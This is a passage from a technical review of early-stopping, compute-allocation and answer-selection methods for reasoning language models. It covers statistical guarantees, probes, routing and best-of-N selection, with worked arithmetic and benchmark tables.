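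Stored benchmark traces also can't show how a controller would affect a longer task. If a model writes code, runs it and then reasons about the result, stopping the first stretch of reasoning early may change the code and everything that follows, so the rest of the stored trace may not show what would have happened.

Developers can use replay after release by letting a small random share of users' traces run to the end and recording where the controller would have stopped them. For each of these traces, the model can write a second answer from the trace up to that point. Comparing the early and full answers limits how much stopping could have changed accuracy, without needing an answer key. If the answers differ on 3% of questions, accuracy can't have changed by more than 3 points.

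## Mathematical guarantees for a stopping rule

Replay measures how a controller did on questions that researchers have already marked. Under a statistical guarantee, the rate of some defined error on new questions will be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses ε, the error rate they can tolerate, and δ, the chance they accept of exceeding ε because the calibration questions (the labelled questions used to set the threshold) were unrepresentative. For example, with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, if many developers each drew their own calibration questions and followed the procedure, at least about 95% of them would have a true error rate of at most 10%.

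A controller proven to work "without losing accuracy" may therefore still lose some, up to a stated limit. The limit's meaning depends on which error it covers.

### Which error to limit

Suppose a developer compares early exit with full reasoning on 100 questions.

| Full reasoning | Early exit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 77 |
| right | wrong | 3 |
| wrong | right | 2 |
| wrong | same wrong answer | 14 |
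| wrong | different wrong answer | 4 |

Stopping early lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%. The early answer is wrong on 21 questions. It differs from the full-reasoning answer on 9 questions, and on 3 of those it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A controller that must always answer can't guarantee an overall error rate of 5%, because this model gets 20 questions wrong even with full reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) instead lets the user limit how often answers are wrong when the controller stops early. It adds a second threshold, for giving up on questions the model is unlikely to solve within its token budget.

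Limiting changed answers avoids this problem, because a controller that never stops early never changes an answer. This limit also requires no answer key, but it counts the two improvements and the four swaps between wrong answers as errors.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) limits to 3% the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and early exit gets wrong. Accuracy can't drop by more than this share, as the formula for the change in accuracy shows. This limit is closest to what most people would mean by not losing accuracy, but it requires an answer key.

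### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Applied to early exit, the procedure works like this:

1. The developer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. The developer replays the whole controller at each threshold on n calibration questions and records the observed error rate R.
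3. For each threshold, the developer supposes that the true error rate is above ε and computes a p-value, which limits how likely an observed rate as low as R would then be.
4. The procedure certifies thresholds whose p-values are small enough.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality, for an observed rate below ε:

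p = exp(−2n(ε − R)²)

With n = 500, ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a controller that makes 25 errors has an observed error rate R of 0.05, half of what the developer can tolerate. The p-value is exp(−2 × 500 × 0.05²) = exp(−2.5) = 0.082, which is above δ, so the threshold still fails. With 20 errors, R is 0.04 and the p-value is exp(−3.6) = 0.027, so the threshold passes.

Testing more thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, so with δ = 0.05 and four thresholds, each would need a p-value of at most 0.0125. Fixed sequence testing usually loses less statistical power. It tests the thresholds in a preset order, compares each p-value with the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

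| Threshold | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.002 | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.027 | passes |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.082 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | – | not tested |

The developer can use 0.90, whereas Bonferroni would have certified only 0.95. Each test can use the full δ because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without certifying the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds for any order chosen in advance. If the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, the procedure may stop before it reaches a good threshold, but the guarantee still holds.

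The choice of p-value greatly affects how many errors are allowed and how many calibration questions are needed. When each question either has an error or doesn't, the developer can compute the chance of seeing so few errors directly from the binomial distribution. In the example above, the binomial p-value would allow up to 38 errors in 500 questions, while Hoeffding's allows 22. The gap is wider when the limit is lower. To certify a limit of 2%, a controller that made no errors would need 149 calibration questions with the binomial p-value and 3,745 with Hoeffding's.

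Each calibration question counts once, however many times the controller checks its trace, because a rule with a 5% chance of a mistake at each check could have a much higher chance of making one over the whole trace. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with repeated checks by taking the highest score in each calibration trace. It sets the threshold so that the probability that a new trace of the same kind ever crosses it is at most a chosen value.

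### What a guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the live questions to come from the same distribution. Dong and colleagues set a 5% limit on lost answers and found that controllers certified on one benchmark and used on another exceeded it in 18 of 44 pairs. Certifying the controllers again on the new benchmark brought the rate of lost answers under 5% in every pair. After recertification, a probe that ranks answers badly on a new topic would probably save few tokens, but it would no longer break the guarantee.

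The guarantee also limits only the average loss across questions, which can be small even when the loss on a minority of them is large. Suppose early exit loses 1% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and 90% of questions are easy. The overall loss is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, which meets a 5% limit. A developer who cares about the hard questions would need to test them separately, with enough labelled examples.

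A controller with a useless probe can still get a valid guarantee by rarely stopping the model early. A controller can also get one without a probe. Dong and colleagues certified a rule that cuts every trace at the same number of tokens. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, this rule saved 20.5% of tokens, compared with 22.7% for a small classifier that read the model's trial answers. The classifier's advantage was much larger for Qwen3 models on mathematics with free-form answers, where it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed cutoff at the 5% limit, while accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

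*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) presents a stopping rule intended to work without calibration data. An e-process is a running total of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often a controller checks it. The method keeps one total for committing to an answer and another for abstaining. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset tested, lowering α reduced both kinds of error. This makes α a useful control, but it doesn't show that the error rates stay below α. The evidence for committing grows as intermediate answers stabilise, so it can also grow when a model settles on a wrong answer.

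### Thought Calibration

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, applied Learn then Test to linear probes. They picture a trace as a growing tree of ideas, where each step adds an idea, follows an existing branch or goes back. Reasoning can stop when the tree stops growing. A controller can't see this tree, so they trained probes to estimate three things that might stand in for it:

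- **Correct:** the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped now.
- **Consistent:** the probability that its answer now would match its answer at the end of the trace.
- **Novel leaf:** the probability that the current step attempts an answer, multiplied by the probability that it contains nothing new.

A step is a stretch of text between paragraph breaks that contains "wait" or "but". Each step is represented by the average of its tokens' last-layer hidden states, compressed to 256 numbers. The controller averages the probe's output over ten steps and stops when this average reaches the threshold. The training labels came from Qwen3-32B.

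In one of their examples, the trace first gives the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, where the consistency probe's output is 0.72. The output falls to 0.48 while the model rechecks its formula, then rises to 0.99 at step 41, when the model gets 63 again. The probe seems to detect agreement between repeated attempts.

Wu and colleagues used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics and science questions, with 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. They applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B. On the test questions, it cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had written the traces in this dataset, so the test measured how much of another model's reasoning the three models needed to answer.

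Wu and colleagues then tested the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B probes on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. The method saved at most 20% of tokens, and on MATH-500 it only matched a fixed token budget. The consistency probe generally stayed within its error limits, but the correctness probe was overconfident, even though it had been trained with the answer key. They had expected this overconfidence because the model cannot solve some questions however long it reasons. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained Thought Calibration for other models, it lost a lot of accuracy.

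The guarantee is also indirect, because it limits the consistency probe's average error, while a developer wants to know how often stopping changes the answer. Wu and colleagues define the risk on each question as 1 − f if the answer matches the final one and f if it doesn't, where f is the probe's output when the controller stops. They then limit the average risk over questions. If the probe is perfectly calibrated and outputs 0.9, only 10% of such answers change, but the average risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

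The risk still limits the share of changed answers. If the controller stops only when f is at least θ, every changed answer adds at least θ to the total, so the share of changed answers is at most the risk divided by θ. With a risk of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.8, at most 12.5% of answers could change, which also limits the loss of accuracy.

The printed test has two other problems. It uses the binomial p-value for a risk that takes fractional values, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply the binomial probability by e, about 2.7, to keep the test valid. It also uses the same symbol for the tolerated risk and the level of the test. Read literally, this means a tolerance of 0.5, the highest tried, would let the certification fail half the time. These may be slips in the write-up. The experiment can't show whether they are, because with only 50 test questions, an observed error rate near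 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues expect the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises and the model reasons for longer. Traces that move from a right answer to a wrong one break that pattern for correctness. This could reduce the method's savings, but it wouldn't invalidate a properly computed guarantee.

### Conformal exits in Lynx

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) let the controller stop only where the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To get training labels, they cut each trace just before each cue, made the model answer immediately, and checked its answer against the answer key. The label therefore describes the answer that early exit would produce, which avoids a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' replay test. The probe reads hidden states from two middle layers and the last layer. It is a small neural network, so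 its results are not evidence for a linear signal.

Conformal prediction then sets the threshold using a confidence level c that the user picks, such as 0.95. According to the formulas in the paper, the controller takes the calibration cues where stopping would give a correct answer and sets the threshold so that a share c of them would pass. This ensures that the controller misses few safe chances to stop. But the threshold doesn't limit how many unsafe cues pass, so this method can't support the paper's claim that at least a share c of early exits will be correct.

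The paper's worked examples follow a different rule from the printed formula. At each cue, the controller forms a set of plausible labels, which can contain "right", "wrong" or both, and stops only if the set contains "right" alone. At one cue, the probe gives a probability of 0.84, but both labels remain plausible, so the model continues. The reported results also fit this rule better, since savings grow as c falls, while the printed formula would make them shrink.

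Even the stricter rule doesn't necessarily limit the share of exits that are wrong. Suppose it accepts 5% of unsafe cues and 90% of safe ones. If 900 of 1,000 cues are unsafe, the controller would accept 45 unsafe cues and 90 safe ones, and a third of the accepted cues would give wrong answers. The chance of a wrong exit also grows with the number of unsafe cues in a trace. With ten unsafe cues and an independent 5% chance of stopping at each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Calibrating the whole controller on questions, as Learn then Test does, would avoid both problems.

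Akgül and colleagues trained and calibrated the probes on MATH and used them unchanged elsewhere, so the assumption of matching distributions fails in most of their tests. The table shows their results with greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely next token.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, c = 0.95 | Tokens saved | Accuracy, c = 0.80 | Tokens saved |
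|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 78.8% | 40% | 76.8% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 68.0% | 76.2% | 35% | 70.2% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 3% | 23.3% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 40.5% | 40.4% | 11% | 41.2% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7% | 26% | 90.4% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% | 87.0% | 36% |
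| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% | 50.0% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B, CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% | 84.9% | 46% |

The best evidence here for transfer beyond mathematics comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where both models used 46% fewer tokens at c = 0.80 with no loss of accuracy. On AIME, the same setting lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by 20 points, or 6 of 30 questions.

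The small model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.2 points, a relative gain of 12% that appears in the abstract as "up to 12 points". Much of this gain may come from traces that, without early exit, hit the 13,000-token limit before finishing. Akgül and colleagues give this explanation for their third model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, which used an average of 12,965 tokens on GSM8K's school problems. Early exit raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 85.5%. With random sampling at temperature 0.6, the small model no longer gained accuracy on MATH-500 at c = 0.95, but it still saved 32% of tokens.

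### Optimal stopping in OS-Pruner

All these methods use a fixed threshold, which can't separate a trace that is about to reach the answer from one that never will. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, instead put a price on tokens and ask whether more reasoning is worth its cost. Stopping after L tokens earns

reward = A − λL

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the price of a token. At λ = 0.00005, another 2,000 tokens cost 0.10, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

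The state s is the question and the trace so far. Let A(s) be the chance of a right answer if the model stops now. Tokens already written cost the same either way, so the best achievable value from here on is

V(s) = max{A(s), E[V(s′) − λ × tokens in the next step]}

where s′ is the state after one more step and E is the average over the steps the model might write. The second term is the continuation value. The best rule stops when A(s) is at least as large as the continuation value, which differs from one state to the next.

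Suppose two traces each currently have a 50% chance of being correct. With 2,000 more tokens, the first would reach 90% and the second would stay at 50%. If we subtract 0.10 for the extra tokens, continuing is worth 0.80 for the first and 0.40 for the second, while stopping is worth 0.50 for either. The best rule therefore continues the first and stops the second, but a threshold on the current chance of being correct must treat both the same way.

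Ehab and colleagues prove that the reward lost by using a fixed threshold can be arbitrarily large relative to the reward it obtains. Their proof uses two equally likely states in which the current answer has the same small chance a of being right. One more token makes the answer right in the good state, while many more tokens lead to a wrong answer in the bad state. With a = 0.01 and a penalty of λ = 0.01 per token, the best rule continues only in the good state, for an expected reward of (0.99 + 0.01)/2 = 0.50. If the bad path is at least 97 tokens long, no threshold has an expected reward above 0.01. This extreme case was built for the proof and doesn't show how much reward thresholds lose on real traces. The better rule works only if something in the trace or hidden states distinguishes the good state from the bad one.

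OS-Pruner learns a probability of stopping at the end of each paragraph, without explicitly estimating the continuation value. It uses a linear layer on top of a fine-tuned copy of the model's last two layers, and leaves the original model unchanged. For training, Ehab and colleagues took about 40,000 mathematics problems, generated a trace for each, and forced an answer after every paragraph. They could then calculate the average reward of any stopping policy on the stored traces and adjust the policy to increase it. When they started with a low penalty per token, the policy almost never stopped, so they began with a higher one and gradually reduced it.

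They compared OS-Pruner with a correctness classifier that had the same architecture and a fixed threshold. The savings below are calculated from the average lengths they report.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, classifier | Tokens saved | Accuracy, OS-Pruner | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 87.5% | 41% | 88.0% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 77.4% | 76.9% | 33% | 78.1% | 61% |
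| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 48.0% | 47.9% | 0% | 47.1% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 93.4% | 92.4% | 15% | 92.7% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92.3% | 92.0% | 6% | 89.4% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 67.5% | 67.4% | 1% | 66.0% | 6% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the two easier datasets, OS-Pruner saved more tokens than the classifier and was more accurate. The paper's text gives a saving of 52.8% on MATH-500, but its table implies 61%, so the figure is uncertain. The advantage is less clear for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, where OS-Pruner's larger saving came with a loss of 2.9 points in accuracy. The classifier might have saved more there at a lower threshold, but Ehab and colleagues tried none below 0.7. They also report each method at the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length, which somewhat favours OS-Pruner because they tried more settings for it.

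The way Ehab and colleagues collected answers also affects these results. They forced the model to give its final answer with no further reasoning, even after a complete trace. This lowered the full-reasoning accuracy on MATH-500, because the models sometimes leave part of the calculation for the answer section. When the models could answer freely, gpt-oss-20b still gave only an answer after an early stop, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often continued reasoning in the answer section, which made the token savings harder to control.

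OS-Pruner improves the average trade-off between accuracy and token use, but it doesn't limit how many correct answers are lost. On AIME, it cut the tokens of DRPO-7B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained to write shorter traces, by 54%, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. A developer could add a limit by training policies with different token penalties and using them as the candidates in Learn then Test, which would test them in order from the lowest penalty and stop at the first policy that fails.

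## Spending compute by question and by sample

Besides stopping a trace early, a controller can use a probe before reasoning starts to decide how many attempts a question gets or which model should answer it. After several attempts have finished, it can use a probe to choose among them. Probes do fairly well at dividing compute among questions, because that mainly requires an estimate of difficulty. Results have been much less consistent for choosing among attempts at one question.

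### The value of another attempt

Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, and the system can recognise a right answer, for example by running tests on a program. A second attempt matters only if the first one failed, so it adds p(1 − p) to the chance of success. In general, attempt number k adds

p(1 − p)^(k−1)

| Attempt | Gain at p = 0.05 | Gain at p = 0.5 | Gain at p = 0.95 |
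|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

A second attempt raises the chance of solving a question most when p = 0.5, by about five times as much as when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The model has probably solved the easy question already, and it will probably fail the hard one again. If six attempts were split evenly among the three questions, the model would solve 1.85 of them on average. It would solve 1.94 with four attempts at the middle question and one at each of the others.

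The best split gives the most compute to questions of medium difficulty only when the budget is small. Attempt k raises the expected number of questions solved most when p = 1/k, so a tenth attempt is most valuable on a question with p = 0.1. With 30 attempts, the best split gives 23 to the hard question, five to the medium one and two to the easy one. This solves 2.66 questions on average, compared with 2.40 when each question gets ten attempts.

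The formula also fails if the system can't recognise right answers and has to take the most common answer. If all wrong attempts agree on the same answer, a majority of three attempts is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore leaves accuracy at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and lowers it to 0.22 when p = 0.3. It works much better when the wrong answers differ.

### Predicting the gain from the question

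Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of dividing attempts in *Learning How Hard to Think*. They trained either a small neural network on the model's last hidden state or a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model to estimate p from the question alone. Neither predictor is a linear probe. Their controller gives each new attempt to the question with the largest predicted gain until the budget runs out.

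When the budget averaged eight or more attempts per question, the controller solved as many mathematics problems with Mathstral-7B as an equal split of attempts did, using 25% to 50% less compute. It gained little at smaller budgets. A question counted as solved if any attempt matched the answer key, so these savings depend on a perfect checker, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge usually isn't available for mathematics.

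Their programming test is more realistic, since unit tests can check a program. The controller did better than dividing the budget equally at budgets below eight attempts, but worse at high budgets. The model had no chance of solving half of the problems, and small prediction errors led the controller to spend its spare budget on them. If the predictor gives one of these problems p = 0.01, the fiftieth attempt appears to add 0.006 to the chance of success, while the eighth attempt at a problem with p = 0.5 adds only 0.004.

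A cruder version avoided this by grouping problems into bins by predicted difficulty and giving every problem in a bin the same number of attempts. At every budget, it did better than dividing attempts equally among all problems. On ordinary chat requests, where a separate model scored the replies, adaptive allocation saved at most 10%.

### Routing to cheaper models

A controller can also route each question to one of several models, or to one of several effort settings of the same model. It picks the option with the highest value of

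V × p̂ − ĉ

where p̂ is the predicted chance of a right answer, ĉ is the predicted cost and V is what a right answer is worth. In this invented example, a right answer is worth 1 cent, the cheap model costs 0.01 cents and the expensive one 0.30 cents.

| Question | p̂, cheap | p̂, expensive | Net value, cheap | Net value, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
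| Very hard | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Only questions of medium difficulty are worth sending to the expensive model. A rule based only on the cheap model's chance of success would waste money by sending very hard questions to the expensive model too.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests a router of this kind with five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. A linear probe for each option predicts success before generation. The chosen option then answers five times, and the most common answer is used as the final answer. The table shows results on 5,000 MATH questions.

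| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, moderate weight on cost | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, no weight on cost | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router with perfect knowledge of success | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The paper mainly claims that the router matches the accuracy of high effort at 70% lower cost. Medium effort costs 71% less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. Comparing the router with medium effort is a fairer measure of what the probes contribute, and there the router costs 12% less and is 0.3 points more accurate. A simpler router that chooses between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and medium effort costs 17% less than medium effort at the same accuracy. Routing with no weight on cost may give the most impressive result, because it is one point more accurate than the best single option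 and still costs 29% less.

The router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort on AIME 2025 at roughly a third less cost, but this test has only 30 questions. It saved nothing on GSM8K, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was equally accurate and slightly cheaper.

### Predicting the cost as well

That router uses a fixed cost for each option, but the output length of reasoning models varies far too much between questions for that to be accurate. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) reports that on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a model's 90th-percentile output was 11 to 121 times as long as its 10th-percentile output, depending on the model. Milios and Pal therefore trained linear probes to predict both success and output length for each option.

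Their probes use the hidden states of a "scout", a 4-billion-parameter model separate from the models that will answer. The scout processes the question without writing anything. *LLM Router* (2026) likewise separates the model that supplies the hidden states from the one whose success the router predicts. This separation allows routing to closed models. Because the scout processes only the question, the probes can't detect anything about a particular attempt.

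Milios and Pal routed questions from nine datasets among five options: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at two effort settings, and deepseek-v4-flash. On eight of the datasets, predicting length for each question saved 9% to 33% at equal accuracy, compared with a router that used each option's median length. These savings measure only what the length probes add to an existing router.

Comparing a router with a random mix of options is a better test of whether routing is worthwhile. For example, sending a random half of the questions to each of two models gives the average of their accuracies at the average of their costs, without a probe. The full router cost 15% to 47% less than such a mix on six datasets, but no less on the other three. When the router used the same success probes with median lengths instead of predicted ones, it failed to beat the mix on AIME and MMLU-Pro, a broad test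 of knowledge.

Most of these savings require accepting somewhat lower accuracy. On every dataset, deepseek-v4-flash alone was the most accurate option or within 1.6 points of it, and the router could rarely improve on the best option. Accepting accuracy five points below that of deepseek-v4-flash saved 15% to 40% on six datasets. When Milios and Pal set V in advance on calibration questions, as a developer would have to, accuracy fell short of the target by 2.2 to 5.3 points.

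The probes generally transferred well, but not to every benchmark. Probes trained on three other programming benchmarks saved 26% on LiveCodeBench, nearly as much as the 28% saved by probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, a router trained elsewhere used 3% more compute than one that relied on median lengths. However, a few labels helped considerably. On five datasets, length probes trained on just 20 labelled questions achieved half to four fifths of their full saving.

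### Why attempts at one question are harder to rank

In best-of-N selection, a model makes N attempts at a question and the controller keeps the one with the best score. Question difficulty can't help it choose, because difficulty is the same for every attempt. The probe needs a signal that separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, which is usually much weaker than the signal across questions. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95 across questions but about 0.65 within them.

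Selection is also harder than the AUROC suggests, because best-of-N succeeds only if a right attempt outscores every wrong one. Suppose a question has 12 attempts, and the scores of right and wrong attempts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Right attempts out of 12 | Random choice succeeds | Probe succeeds, AUROC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% |
| 6 | 50% | 73% |

Even with a within-question AUROC of 0.90, the probe would pick the only right attempt among 12 just 58% of the time. Majority vote would usually miss it too. But if six of the 12 are right, the vote succeeds unless all six wrong attempts give the same answer. Majority vote uses every attempt and needs no training, so it is hard to outperform when the wrong answers differ from one another.

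### A probe that lost to majority vote

Yuan and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on mathematics problems with two chat models. They kept the attempt with the lowest predicted chance of error.

| Model and attempts | Random attempt | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3 attempts | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8 attempts | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
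| Qwen2.5-3B, 12 attempts | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 attempts | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

Random selection should be equally accurate for any number of attempts, so its variation between 56% and 60% on the smaller model roughly shows the noise. The probe's 6-point lead over random selection with 12 attempts could be partly luck, but it also trails majority vote by 13 points, which is harder to explain by luck.

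The probe's training probably contributed to this result. Yuan and colleagues trained it on only one trace per question, so it could fit the data without learning to distinguish two attempts at the same question.

### Distance to past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, got better results from hidden states with a method that has no trained weights. For each trace, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. They then compute

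score = average over layers of ‖Δh_l − v_l‖

where Δh_l is the change at layer l and v_l is the average change at that layer over 10,000 right traces. A lower score means the trace is more like past successes. The right traces came from older AIME and MATH questions, with 32 attempts sampled per question. This isn't a linear probe, since the score is a distance instead of a weighted sum, but it is a similarly simple use of the hidden states.

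CLUE ranked 64 attempts per question from three reasoning models. The table compares a majority vote over all 64 with CLUE's top-ranked attempt and with a vote among its top 16.

| Model and dataset | Average attempt | Vote, all 64 | CLUE, best attempt | Vote, CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
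| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

The attempt CLUE ranked highest beat the vote in four of the nine cases, tied in two and lost in three. For Polaris-4B on GPQA, it was less accurate than the average attempt. A vote among the top 16 attempts won in seven cases and tied in two. Most of the wins are small, since a gain of 3.3 points on AIME is one question. The largest gain, for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, is four questions. Still, the consistency across models is fairly good evidence that the ranking contains some information about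 which attempts at the same question are correct.

The change in hidden states from start to end may reflect the length of an attempt rather than correctness itself, because wrong attempts at competition problems are often longer than right ones. Liang and colleagues don't compare CLUE with a baseline that prefers shorter traces.

### Scoring each step

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, scored individual reasoning steps instead of whole traces. Their predictor, a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, uses the reasoning model's attention to the last few tokens and its next-token probabilities, so its success isn't evidence about a linear signal in the hidden states. They trained it on 32,000 solutions to 10,800 problems, using DeepSeek-R1 to mark each step as right or wrong. Each attempt gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

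For Qwen3-8B with ten attempts per question, they report a majority vote on three datasets.

| Dataset | One attempt | Majority vote | Attempt with fewest steps | Step-level predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| StrategyQA | 86.8% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| ScienceQA | 92.7% | 92.5% | 96.3% | 96.9% |

On GSM8K, the predictor and the vote were practically tied. The predictor clearly beat voting on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and ScienceQA, which is multiple choice. Voting didn't help on these two, presumably because the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. On ScienceQA, choosing the attempt with the fewest steps captured most of the gain. On a set of trip-planning problems, that rule was right 23.4% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the predictor and 8.1% for a single attempt. A selection method should therefore have to beat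 choosing the attempt with the fewest steps, as well as majority voting.

### Reconciling the results

The disagreement arises partly because voting helps more in some tests than in others. In Yuan and colleagues' test with 12 attempts, voting raised the smaller model's accuracy by 19 points over a random attempt. Voting added nothing on the two question sets where Ni and colleagues' predictor clearly won, and at most 5 points on Nemotron-1.5B's AIME 2025 and GPQA questions and on all three Polaris-4B sets. But CLUE's largest win came where voting added nearly 12 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

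How the studies used the scores also matters. Yuan and colleagues always took the best-scoring attempt, so one misleading score could produce a wrong answer. CLUE was most reliable when its ranking was used only to choose which attempts could vote. Filtering attempts this way might have made Yuan and colleagues' weak probe useful, or at least less harmful.

Liang and colleagues think the type of model matters. They found that CLUE works well on models trained with reinforcement learning but helps little or not at all on models trained to imitate reasoning text, which get no direct feedback on failed attempts. This would fit the lack of a within-question effect in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But the DeepSeek-8B model in their main results also learned from another model's reasoning text, and CLUE improved its vote on all three datasets, though the gains were too small to settle whether the type of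 model matters.

The amount and kind of training data seems the more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues had 100 traces from 100 questions, while the other two studies had tens of thousands of traces, with several attempts per question. Researchers could check this by training the same linear probe on one attempt per question and then on many, keeping the model and the total number of traces the same.

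None of these selection methods saves tokens by itself. CLUE needs the hidden states from the end of the reasoning, so all 64 attempts have to finish. Stopping weak attempts early would save compute, but Bulut found almost no signal in the first 512 tokens of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces that separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Ni and colleagues tried selection during generation, sampling five versions of each step and continuing with the best. Accuracy on MATH was 74.8%, compared with 92.4% for one ordinary attempt. They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 to make the steps more varied, which probably caused much of the loss.

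## Independent comparisons and the cost of running a controller

A controller can decide when to stop without reading hidden states, by interrupting the reasoning and asking the model for a trial answer. This requires no trained probe, but generating trial answers takes extra tokens and time, while a probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. A probe is therefore worth training only if it beats these simpler methods on the same questions, or saves enough time by avoiding the interruptions.

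### Signals that need no probe

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which measures the model's confidence in a trial answer. When the model is about to write a word such as "wait", DEER inserts a request for the final answer instead. It takes the probability p of the most likely token at each of the answer's n positions and computes the geometric mean:

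C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence C is above 0.95, the controller stops the reasoning. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.956, so the controller would stop the reasoning.

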